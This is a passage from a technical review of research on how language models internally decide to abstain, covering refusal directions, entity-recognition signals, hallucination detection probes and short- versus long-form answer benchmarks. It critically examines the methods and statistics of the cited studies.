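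The evidence for the order is less convincing. The researchers took the part of the final-layer knowledge direction that safety refusals do not share, and measured how far the activations at each layer extend along it. Activations for knowledge and safety prompts stayed close together through most of the model and separated sharply near the end. But the way the researchers defined the reference direction guarantees that the two separate in opposite directions at the final layer. Activations also tend to grow with depth, which makes late differences look larger. The separation remained late with reference directions from other layers, which makes the result more credible. However, the uneven probe transfer appears in early layers, so the model has some information about the type of refusal well before the supposed second step.

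The behavioral tests added each refusal direction to the prompt's activations in the three tuned models. Refusals of the harmless control prompts rose sharply in Llama, moderately in Qwen and only slightly in Gemma. Random directions served as a comparison. In a published example, adding the part specific to knowledge refusals made the model cite a lack of information, while adding the part specific to safety made it cite safety concerns. The directions can therefore influence both whether a model refuses and what reason it gives. The scoring identified refusals by stock phrases, which can overstate their number. The tests covered only tuned models, so they don't show whether tuning strengthened the link between the direction and refusing.

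### Ambiguity, ignorance and harm

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, add a third reason to abstain, which is that the question is ambiguous. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. For each reason, they built pairs of prompts that differ in one phrase:

| Reason | Should abstain | Should answer |
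|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Lack of knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (invented) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harm | how to pick a lock on a front door | how to draft a weekly meal plan |

For each reason to abstain, they averaged the difference in activations over 64 pairs of matched prompts to get a direction, then used it to steer the model on 128 other pairs. In the middle layers, adding a direction raised abstention and subtracting it lowered abstention, except where the model already refused every harmful request. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect. Directions from unmatched prompts, such as invented questions from one dataset and real ones from another, worked less well.

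Steering with either the knowledge or the harm direction changed abstention for all three reasons (lack of knowledge, harm and ambiguity). The ambiguity direction changed abstention for lack of knowledge but not for harm. In one example, Qwen3-4B at first did not recall a character called Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, but after the researchers subtracted the harm direction, it named an invented actress, "Emily Lacey". An edit meant to weaken safety refusals can therefore also make a model hallucinate.

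Itai and colleagues' directions are much less alike than those of Son and colleagues. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine was 0.19 between knowledge and harm, 0.16 between knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between harm and ambiguity. Random directions in this model would typically give about 0.02. Differences in method could explain the gap. Itai and colleagues drew their knowledge and harm prompts from different datasets, while Son and colleagues matched them by topic and wording. Son and colleagues also chose the layer with the highest cosine, whereas the 0.19 is between directions from two different layers. The size of the shared part is therefore uncertain, but the steering results are good evidence that it exists.

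The shared direction is also only part of the mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing a direction for safety refusals from a model. Unnecessary refusals of harmless prompts fell towards zero, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of requests in several categories unrelated to safety, including incomplete questions and questions with no determinate answer. Those remaining refusals must partly depend on something other than the removed direction. Training could strengthen the shared direction without improving the model's ability to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't, which would produce the general tendency to refuse seen in Llama after safety training.

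### Making a known name unknown

The most direct way to test the recognition signal is to train that signal and leave the refusal behavior alone. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, came close to doing this for a different purpose. They wanted a model to forget a person, such as Stephen King, and used the method of Ferrando and colleagues to find latents for known and unknown names. They then trained the model to minimize

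$$\sum_{j \in \text{known}} \max(p_j + c,\, 0) \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{unknown}} \max(-p_j + c,\, 0)$$

where $p_j$ is a latent's score at the last token of the name, before the threshold, and $c$ is 1. The first sum is zero once every known latent scores below −1, and the second is zero once every unknown latent scores above 1. The training text is only the name, with no question and no example of a refusal.

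For 100 famous people, the share of test questions whose replies contained the correct answer fell from 81.1% to 46.8% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 80.1% to 57.1% in Gemma 2 9B. Performance on related facts about other subjects fell by less than two points. In a closer analysis of 20 people, training continued until recall was gone or training reached its limit. The name's activation then also contained far fewer related words in the middle and later layers. By contrast, an established method that trains a model to make particular text less likely left those words almost unchanged.

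This shows that training can shift the recognition latents and reduce recall, but it doesn't show that the model then abstained. The score measures only whether a reply contains the right answer, so "I don't know" and an invented answer both count as successful forgetting. Yamashita and colleagues report no refusal rate, but they describe the model as still writing fluent text about Stephen King without the correct facts, which sounds more like hallucination than abstention.

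Counting refusals in these models would help test the shared-mechanism hypothesis. If a model began to decline both short questions about Stephen King and requests for his biography, the existing link from recognition to declining would be enough for both formats. If it invented answers instead, training to abstain would also have to build or strengthen that link. The test would need a comparison with other forgetting methods, because this training also removes facts and may change more than the recognition signal.

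### What the last prompt token can show

Son et al. and Itai et al. both computed their directions at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. That position is good for predicting the first words, but the opening doesn't always determine the rest of the reply. When Minder et al. strengthened chat-only latents related to safety refusals, Gemma responded to "How do I make cheese?" by refusing or objecting to stereotypes, and then explained how to make cheese.

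Kazei found a similar limit when he steered Qwen3-1.7B away from refusing. Most of its refusals became wrong answers, while its correct answers stayed correct. He concludes that the steering direction controls how the reply begins but does not change what the model knows. For a biography, such a direction might determine whether the model starts writing, but not which facts it includes.

Much of what chat training changes is concentrated at the start of a reply. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's layer-13 activations into the later layers of the chat model and compared the predictions with those of the normal chat model. The predictions differed more than three times as much over the second to tenth tokens as over the full reply. Adding the crosscoder's latents removed 78% of the difference in those early tokens but 59% over the full reply. Over the full reply, adding the part of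 the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to capture removed slightly more of the difference than adding the latents did. A search for chat-only latents is therefore more likely to find what makes a model open with a refusal than what makes it leave out a doubtful birth date several sentences later.

Another of the 134 chat-only latents tracks the length of reply the user wants, and among the published examples it fires most strongly on a request for a paragraph. A model could therefore treat the two requests about Oldenby differently before it starts writing, even if his name registers as equally unfamiliar in both. A test of this would change the length latent while holding the recognition signal fixed, then check the reply's later claims as well as its opening.

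## Recognising the entity without knowing the fact

A model can recognise Barack Obama and still complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". It has many facts about Obama, and several involve Chicago. Entity recognition can't prevent this error, because the signal that marks Obama as familiar is correct. Cheang and colleagues use this example to argue that such errors come from much the same internal process as correct answers. They then test how this affects detecting errors and training a model to decline.

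A model can clearly recognise an entity and still know little about it. Even the smallest of the Polish models that Brzezinka studied had a very clear familiarity signal. Yet when he asked that model five times who each of 42 famous athletes was, it did not get all five answers fully correct for any athlete. The largest model got all five fully correct for 19 athletes. The small models usually identified the athlete but then added invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

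### Sorting errors by their dependence on the name

Cheang and colleagues had the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The missing fact was always the person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They avoided facts such as citizenship, which a model can often guess from the name alone.

For each wrong answer, they measured how much it depended on the name. They ran the model again with attention from the name blocked, so that later tokens could not read it, and compared the next-token probabilities before ($P$) and after ($Q$). Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

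$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log_2\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of "Chicago" falls from 80% to 10% once the model can no longer read "Barack Obama". If all other tokens count as one option, the divergence is 0.40. For an obscure person called Brenda Johnston, the probability of "Portland" might fall from 12% to 10%, a divergence of less than 0.001.

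The cut-off is the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers with a higher divergence are associated hallucinations, meaning that they depend strongly on what the model links to the name. The other wrong answers are unassociated hallucinations.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
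| Mistral 7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of Llama's errors, but that share depends on a strict cut-off, which is how much correct answers depend on the name on average. Some correct answers, perhaps half, fall below that average, so a wrong answer can depend on the name as much as many correct ones do and still count as unassociated.

Unassociated errors can also occur when the name is familiar. Cheang and colleagues grouped people by their monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least viewed, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most viewed, 52% were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. So even for the most popular people, about seven errors in ten depended little on the name. The model presumably recognized many of these people but didn't know the fact requested, such as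 the mother's name, and guessed generically.

### What the sorting guarantees

Associated hallucinations are defined by attention to the name, so it is circular to find that this attention matters for producing them. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this but respond that two other interventions gave the same pattern. One corrupted the activations at the name, and the other corrupted those at the last token of the prompt. Both changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors.

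These interventions are not fully independent, because attention carries the name's vector forward. If blocking that transfer changes the answer, corrupting the vector will usually change it too. Measurements made without intervening in the model are better evidence. In Llama, the vectors at the name were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in layers 10 to 15. The page-view results also involve no intervention.

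Attention to a name carries its spelling as well as any facts about the person, so an answer can depend heavily on the name without any knowledge behind it. For example, a model might guess a father's name from the child's surname. Such guesses probably don't produce most associated errors, because those errors should then be common for obscure people, and they are very rare there.

The circularity has little effect on the most important comparison, between associated errors and correct answers. The sorting ensures that both depend on the name, but it doesn't prevent a probe from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

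### What detectors can separate

To make that comparison, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 new examples of each. They also tried two simple scores that need no access to activations. These are the AUCs for Llama:

| Signal | Associated errors vs. correct | Unassociated errors vs. correct |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
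| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Person's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral gave similar results, with 0.46 to 0.63 for associated errors and 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones. Answer probability does no better than chance on associated errors, so Llama is about as confident in "Chicago" when it is wrong as when it is right. Asking the question five times and checking whether the answers agree does little better, with an AUC of 0.62. The best probe reaches 0.69, so the activations hold some information about correctness, but too little to rely on. Popularity alone does nearly as well as the probes on unassociated errors, which suggests that much of the probes' success comes from detecting how well known the person is.

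Popularity may also explain part of a more optimistic result. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on general trivia to predict from the last token of a question whether the model would answer correctly. On questions about notable people's birth years, it reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.83 across six models. Since these questions all asked for the same kind of fact, detecting fame could account for much of the probe's performance. The highest and lowest scores in Mistral 7B fit this explanation. Correct answers about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had some of the highest scores, but so did a wrong answer that put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. Replies of "I don't know" were at the low end, below most other wrong answers. The signal therefore closely tracks whether the model declines to answer, but it would not flag the error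 about Milne.

Brzezinka removed most of the variation in fame by comparing correct and wrong answers about only his 42 famous athletes. In the comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, depending on the model and the grading standard. Some of these AUCs were no higher than a probe achieved on shuffled labels. He treats the 0.93, which came from the largest model, as suggestive.

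Changing the prompt can reveal more than reading the activations once. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) gives an example in which a model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. The model picks Clapton, although the second clue rules him out. In the paper's main dataset, which asks about scientists, strong links between a person and a keyword were about as common when the model answered correctly as when it answered wrongly. Tong, Bai and colleagues then deleted the most influential keyword and had the model answer again. The model often switched from a wrong answer to the correct one, but tended to become uncertain if its first answer had been correct. A detector built on this difference reached an AUC of 0.91 on questions for which the model had the necessary knowledge. However, it needs two candidate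 answers and repeated runs.

In some of these cases, the model should give the correct answer rather than abstain. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that in a substantial fraction of failures, the first token of the correct answer was readable in the middle layers but another token scored higher at the end. They raised the correct token's support to the level typical of successful answers. In most of their models, this ranked the correct token first in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

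### Training a model to refuse each kind of error

If associated errors look like correct answers internally, it should be hard to train a model to replace those errors with refusals while keeping its correct answers. Cheang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions it had answered with one kind of error, now paired with refusals, and 1,000 it had answered correctly, paired with its original answers. They then tested each fine-tuned model on 200 questions of each type, grouped by how the original model had answered.

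| Errors used in training | Refusals: unassociated errors | Refusals: associated errors | Refusals: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | no number given |

The model trained on unassociated errors learned to refuse new ones, but it also refused 29.5% of the questions it used to answer correctly. It refused associated errors at almost the same rate, 28%. So for questions whose answers depend strongly on the name, there was no sign that training taught the model which answers were wrong. One would expect this if training had linked refusing to weak recall.

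Training on associated errors worked poorly even on new errors of the same kind. The 33% refusal rate is only about ten points above the rate for unassociated errors, and it is hard to tell how selective the refusals were without the rate for correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues attribute the failure to the data, since a model needs a pattern shared across the training examples in order to generalize. At layer 25, the last-token activations for two unassociated errors have an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, because little information about the person has reached that token and the shared wording dominates. For associated errors and for correct answers, the average is about 0.2. This explanation is plausible, but the training made only one pass through 2,000 examples and adjusted only a small set of added weights. A longer run with more examples might find a weaker pattern.

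The experiment also suggests another reading of the results from Son and colleagues, whose refusal training sharply reduced Qwen's wrong answers while losing almost no correct ones. They did not sort errors by type. If most of Qwen's errors were unassociated, as Llama's are here, Qwen could have improved this much without learning anything about associated errors.

A suggestive surname can lead a model to answer a question about a person it has never seen. For example, it might confidently state Marek Oldenby's nationality because of how "Oldenby" sounds. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on profiles of invented people, controlling the probability $\rho$ that a person's surname determined an attribute such as birthplace. They then taught the models to reply "I don't know" to questions about people who were not in the training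 data. As $\rho$ rose, the models declined fewer questions about new unknown people and recalled fewer facts about known ones. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

### Signals for single facts

These results seem to conflict with *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025), which reports a signal for individual facts. Its premise is that knowledge of an entity is often partial. For 1,865 of the 3,669 football players, films, cities and songs in the study, Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one fact and failed on at least one other. A probe trained to separate known from "forgotten" facts reached an AUC of 0.90 on test data.

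The difference is not one of position. Both studies read activations at the last token of the prompt, and their prompts have the same structure. "The name of the father of [person] is" and "The city of birth for the player Youri Djorkaeff is" both put the relation first, then the name, then "is". The labels differ much more:

| | Errors sorted by attention | Facts sorted by the rank of the correct answer |
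|---|---|---|
| Facts | parents, spouses and birth dates | four facts each about players, films, cities and songs |
| Positive label | the model answered correctly | correct tokens mostly among the model's top 500 candidates |
| Negative label | the model answered wrongly, split by dependence on the name | correct tokens mostly in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary |
| Best AUC | 0.69 for associated errors, 0.93 for unassociated | 0.90 |

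Suppose a model ranks "Chicago" first and "Honolulu" second as Obama's birthplace. Cheang and colleagues would count this as an error, and probably as an associated one. Tamoyan and colleagues would count the fact as known, because "Honolulu" is well inside the top 500. Their probe is therefore not required to distinguish this kind of error from a correct answer.

An AUC of 0.90 also doesn't require a signal for single facts. Suppose that a quarter of the entities are fully known, a quarter are fully unknown, and the model knows half the facts about each of the rest. Now take a signal that ranks these three groups perfectly but contains no information about individual facts. Half of the known facts belong to fully known entities, so they outrank every unknown fact. The other half belong to mixed entities. They outrank the unknown facts about fully unknown entities and tie with those about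 mixed ones:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\right) = 0.875$$

The split is invented, except for the share of mixed entities, and real signals don't rank names perfectly. But the probe could also use the relation, since some kinds of fact are easier than others regardless of the entity. Tamoyan and colleagues do not report a score for the 1,865 mixed entities alone, where a signal for the name would not help choose between facts about the same entity.

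The relation may matter. Probe accuracy in Gemma 2 2B levels off at around layer 5 of 26. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that at the last token of a prompt, information about the relation starts to control the output before information about the entity does. The gap is 31% to 44% of a model's depth, which would be at least eight layers in Gemma 2 2B. A probe at layer 5 may therefore depend more on what the prompt asks for than on facts about the entity, although information can be readable before it controls the output.

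The relation also affects whether a model declines when it has no facts at all. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four chat models about invented entities, with 15 relations and 200 questions for each. For every relation, they used real examples to fit a single map from the vector for the subject to the vector for the answer:

$$\hat{o} = W_r s + b_r$$

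A relation is more linear the more this map improves on using $s$ itself as the prediction. The relation between a landmark and its country is very linear, while the one between a company and its head is much less so. Models invented answers more often for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a map lets a model produce a plausible answer for any name, but their evidence is only correlational. The type of invented entity also varied with the relation, from stars to companies, although the association remained after they controlled for the length of the name and how much it looked like a real entity.

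The two main results are therefore compatible. Before a model answers, its activations are a good indicator of whether it has relevant information to recall, but a much poorer indicator of whether it will recall the right item. It is still unclear whether the first signal tracks individual facts or mostly reflects the name and the relation separately. Testing the fact-level probe on the mixed entities alone would help settle this, especially if the labels were based on the model's actual answers.

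### A biography under one "known" signal

None of these experiments used paragraphs, and Cheang and colleagues list long-form text as untested, so any conclusion about biographies is an inference. Suppose a biography of a popular person contains 50 claims, with the same mix of outcomes as Llama's answers about the most viewed people. Then 26 would be correct, 7 would be associated errors and 17 would be unassociated errors. A filter based on entity recognition alone could only keep or drop all 50 together.

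A recall signal measured separately for each claim could do better. If it removed every unassociated error and nothing else, 33 claims would remain, 7 of them wrong. This mix is probably too pessimistic for real biographies, because parents and spouses are hard to recall. A model needs the mother's name to answer a question about who she is, but it can leave her out of a biography.

The signal would also have to work in the middle of a paragraph. Tamoyan and colleagues tested their probe, without retraining it, on prompts that began with other facts about the same entity, much like a biography. Accuracy fell from 82% to 65% and the AUC from 0.90 to 0.77. An unrelated sentence about a cat lowered accuracy only to 79%, so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. Earlier facts may also change what the model can recall, in which case labels based on the isolated prompts would no longer be correct.

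Earlier claims could also make associated errors more likely. A biography of Obama would naturally mention Chicago several times, and each mention might raise the probability that the model writes "Chicago" the next time it has to name a city. Training on short questions about obscure people would do little to prevent these errors, because it mostly teaches a model to refuse when recall is weak. In the refusal experiment, that training made Llama withhold correct answers about as often as associated errors. If the same happened claim by claim, the model would omit true and false statements at similar rates, making the biography shorter but not much more accurate.

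## The same facts asked singly and together

A more direct way to compare formats is to ask a model for the same fact twice, once on its own and once as part of a longer answer. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) compared correctness this way with the SLAQ benchmark in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared how often models express uncertainty, which is closer to abstention.

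### Five short questions and one long one

SLAQ covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half popular and half obscure. For each topic, an OpenAI model wrote five short questions and one long question that asks for the same five facts. The long question about the Punic Wars, for example, asks when the first war occurred, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the renowned Carthaginian general was, and what he crossed Italy with. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions by hand and found problems with 77.

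The researchers gave these questions to 16 Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They asked each short question in a separate prompt, so one answer could not influence the next. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each fact was right.

Alignment is the share of facts for which the short and long answers are both right or both wrong. Signed alignment gives a fact +1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if they differ, then takes the average. Here is one topic with invented outcomes:

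| Fact | Short answer | Long answer | Aligned | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the first war | wrong | wrong | yes | −1 |
| Total length of the wars | wrong | wrong | yes | −1 |
| The two powers | right | right | yes | +1 |
| The general | right | wrong | no | 0 |
| What he crossed Italy with | wrong | wrong | yes | −1 |

Four of the five facts are aligned, so alignment is 80%. Signed alignment is (−1 − 1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/5 = −0.4.

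Alignment was between 73% and 78% for almost every model, whatever its size, which is well above chance. For example, a model that got 40% of the short answers and 35% of the long ones right, with no connection between them, would have an alignment of 0.40 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 53%. Some of the disagreement is probably noise from the judge, whose grades matched a human's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones. If its errors on the two were independent, even a perfectly consistent model would appear misaligned on about 12% of facts.

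Signed alignment was negative for every model, from −0.01 to −0.51. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call this their most critical finding, but it adds nothing to the accuracy figures. If $S_k$ and $L_k$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the signed score of each fact is $S_k + L_k - 1$, so the average is

$$\text{Align}_{\pm} = F_S + F_L - 1$$

where $F_S$ and $F_L$ are the shares of short and long answers that are right. In the example, 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. A negative score therefore only means that a model got fewer than half of its answers right across the two formats.

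The scoring also doesn't distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. The judge marks a fact as wrong if the long answer omits it, and "I don't know" also counts as a wrong short answer. Suppose a model declines to name the Carthaginian general in the short answer, then invents a name for him in the long one. Both answers count as wrong, so SLAQ counts the fact as aligned, although this is the inconsistency that matters for abstention.

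### Later facts and runs of errors

All but two of the models were more accurate on short questions than on long ones. The two exceptions had a billion parameters each and did badly on both. In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth.

The researchers suggest that supplying several facts puts a growing load on the model. But the later facts may also be harder, since one model wrote all five questions from a Wikipedia article and may have started with the most prominent fact. Accuracy on the first fact in the long answer was 51.3%, which is high given that most of the tested models got only 30% to 50% of the short questions right and the long format usually lowers accuracy. Comparing short-answer accuracy for the first and fifth questions, or shuffling the order within the long question, would show how much of the drop in accuracy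 comes from position.

Right and wrong answers also came in runs. Accuracy on the next fact rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four correct answers in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three errors in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum, in which each success or error makes another more likely.

Runs of right or wrong answers like these would appear even if no answer influenced the next, because half the topics are popular and half are obscure. Suppose a model gets 70% of facts right on popular topics and 10% on obscure ones. After one right answer, the probability that the topic is popular is 7/8, so the chance of getting the next fact right is 62.5%. After one wrong answer, it is 25%. To show that one answer influences the next, researchers would have to insert a right or wrong answer into the same reply and see whether the model's answer about the next fact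 changes.

The evidence that errors carry forward in conversations is somewhat better. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), models answered a question and two follow-ups, citing sources throughout. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared later. The difficulty of the topic less easily explains why a model would repeat the same wrong reference, although the model might also produce it twice independently.

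### Comparing the components behind two answers

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues then examined whether a model uses the same internal components to give a fact in both formats. They studied four small Qwen models, with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, and 60 facts for each. Each model had answered half of its facts correctly in both formats and half correctly in only one. They excluded facts the model got wrong in both formats, so "aligned" has a narrower meaning here than in the main results.

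The analysis has five steps:

1. **Switch off each component.** A component is an attention head or an MLP layer. The researchers set its output to zero and measure how far the score of an answer token falls:

$$\text{importance}(c,t) = \frac{z_t - z_t^{(-c)}}{z_t}$$

Here $z_t$ is the normal score of token $t$, and $z_t^{(-c)}$ is its score without component $c$. If the score falls from 20 to 17, the component's importance is 0.15.

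2. **Rank the components** by importance.
3. **Assemble a minimal set.** Starting with the most important component, they add components until the set recovers at least 90% of the token's normal score.
4. **Repeat this for the long answer.** They find the words that state the same fact in the long answer and build a set for each of those tokens.
5. **Match the tokens and compare.** The two answers may differ in length and word order. The researchers therefore compare every token in one with every token in the other, then choose the weighted matching that gives the highest total similarity.

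Two of the six similarity measures compare the minimal sets:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|C_{\text{short}} \cap C_{\text{long}}|}{|C_{\text{short}} \cup C_{\text{long}}|} \qquad \text{containment} = \frac{|C_{\text{short}} \cap C_{\text{long}}|}{\min(|C_{\text{short}}|, |C_{\text{long}}|)}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the share of components in either set that appear in both. Containment is the share of the smaller set that also appears in the larger one. If the short answer needs four components, the long answer needs six, and they share two, IoU is 2/8 = 0.25 and containment is 2/4 = 0.5.

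The other four measures are correlations between the importance scores in the two formats. The researchers calculate a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, and a Spearman correlation, which uses only their ranks. They do this separately for attention heads and MLP layers.

All six measures were higher for facts the model got right in both formats. Average IoU was 0.316 for these facts and 0.272 for the others, while containment was 0.552 and 0.499. The differences are statistically clear but small. Even when both answers were right, the two minimal sets shared, on average, less than a third of their combined components. The rankings were more alike, with a Spearman correlation of 0.909 for attention heads and 0.778 for MLP layers. Some of that similarity may come from components that matter for almost any token. Comparing answers to unrelated questions would give a baseline.

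The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from the six measures whether a model had answered correctly in both formats or only one. Its accuracy is given as 78% in the paper's abstract but 76% in the detailed results, compared with 50% for guessing. Its AUC is given as 0.85 in the introduction but 0.81 in the detailed results. The Spearman correlation for attention heads alone reached an AUC of 0.83, so the other five measures seem to add little.

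The prediction is less impressive than it sounds because it can be made only once both answers exist, and comparing their text would then separate the two groups well. In this sample, two correct answers should state the same fact, while a correct and an incorrect answer should differ.

Differences in wording could also explain part of the difference in components. A model probably uses somewhat different components to write "Hannibal" than to write "Hamilcar", whatever the format. If the researchers measured the tokens the model wrote, as their matching of answer spans suggests, the overlap would be lower for misaligned facts even if the format had no effect.

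The experiment also doesn't test the shared-mechanism hypothesis, because it measures correct recall rather than abstention. Every fact in the sample had at least one correct answer, and the components were those that supported an answer token. A model could use different attention heads to recall a fact in each format, even if the same latent marked the name as unfamiliar in both. Or recall could work the same way in both formats, while an unfamiliar name led the model to decline only in short answers.

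SLAQ's topics are also not ideal for studying entity recognition. They come from categories such as algebra, theology and telecommunications, and only about a third of the questions have a named entity as the answer.

### Expressing uncertainty in both formats

UNCLE bears more directly on abstention. It covers 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, with about 4,000 long questions and more than 20,000 short ones. One long question asks for a paragraph about the film *V for Vendetta*, including its length, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Each of these facts also has its own short question. In both formats, the prompt tells the model to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of.

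To find out what a model knows, Yang and colleagues ask each short question five times, with some randomness in the answers. If none of the five is correct, the fact counts as unknown, and otherwise it counts as known. GPT-4o then sorts each fact in the model's final answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Uncertain covers both hedges and explicit refusals to answer. The main measure for abstention is

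$$\text{unknown-to-uncertain rate} = \frac{\text{unknown facts the model expresses uncertainty about}}{\text{all unknown facts}}$$

The table also shows how many of the known facts each model stated correctly:

| Model | Unknown facts: uncertain in long answers | Unknown facts: uncertain in short answers | Known facts: correct in long answers | Known facts: correct in short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
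| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 87.9% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4 | 6.0% | 3.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0% | 2.8% | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.8% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.1% | 2.4% | 81.6% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.8% | 1.9% | 85.4% | 92.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2% | 3.5% | 78.9% | 89.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.9% | 5.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.0% | 4.1% | 79.9% | 85.5% |
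| Qwen2 72B | 2.8% | 4.8% | 84.7% | 92.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models express uncertainty more often in short answers. For unknown facts, this is true of eight of the ten models, though the difference for Qwen2 7B is negligible. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show the opposite pattern. But the main result is that the models almost never admitted not knowing a fact, even when the prompt invited them to. Every rate is 6% or lower, so there is very little abstention to compare between formats. Fine-tuning two of the models raised their rates considerably.

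All ten models were less likely to get known facts right in long answers than in short ones, which agrees with SLAQ. The labels somewhat favor short answers, because Yang and colleagues used short questions to decide which facts were known. Their test is also lenient. A model that gets a fact right only once in five attempts has good reason to hedge, but the benchmark treats the fact as known and counts the hedge as a mistake.

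Because the questions are paired, Yang and colleagues could also check whether a model was uncertain about the same fact in both formats. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B was certain in both formats for 91.8% of facts, and Mistral 7B for 84.5%. Each model was uncertain in both formats for less than 1% of facts. As in SLAQ, high agreement can be misleading when one outcome is very common, since a model that never hedged would have 100% agreement.

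These figures are also hard to reconcile with the other results. The published rates imply that Llama 3 8B expressed uncertainty about roughly 1% of all facts in long answers and 2% in short ones, so it should have been certain in both formats for about 97% of facts, rather than 91.8%. The paper's explanations also conflict on which mismatches were uncertain in the short answer and which in the long one. The comparison of individual facts is therefore weak evidence about how often uncertainty carries over between formats.

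In UNCLE, the judge marks a fact as incorrect if the paragraph omits it, so omission does not count as abstention here either. This is reasonable because the prompt lists the facts to include, which a typical request for a biography does not do.

### Abstention in newer models

The models in UNCLE date from 2023 and 2024, and some newer ones decline much more often in long-form tests. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions about named entities, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a reply that matched the entity's description for 38.8% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama must have declined about 31% and Gemma less than 3%. So models can decline a question outright even when asked for a long answer. But *KGHaluBench* has no matching short questions, so we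 can't tell whether the same models would have declined those more often.

Other benchmarks include both formats but use different questions for each. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has separate tasks for short answers, long answers and invented names. Fan and colleagues report substantially more abstention on short questions than in long, open-ended replies. But their short questions were about invented or very obscure items, while their long ones covered fields such as law and medicine and required citations, so the difference could come from the subject matter or the instructions as well as the format.

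When Fan and colleagues asked short questions, models declined those about invented artworks and research papers more often than those about real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model may have some trace of an obscure item from its training, which makes it more likely to guess. A test that uses only invented names like Marek Oldenby might therefore overstate how well a model abstains on real but obscure people.

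Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, keep the invented name fixed but change what they ask about it. They invented technical terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" and names of events, places and creative works such as "Battle for Wagner". They asked what each one meant or referred to, when it originated and where it was discovered or took place. The table shows how often three of their models answered instead of abstaining:

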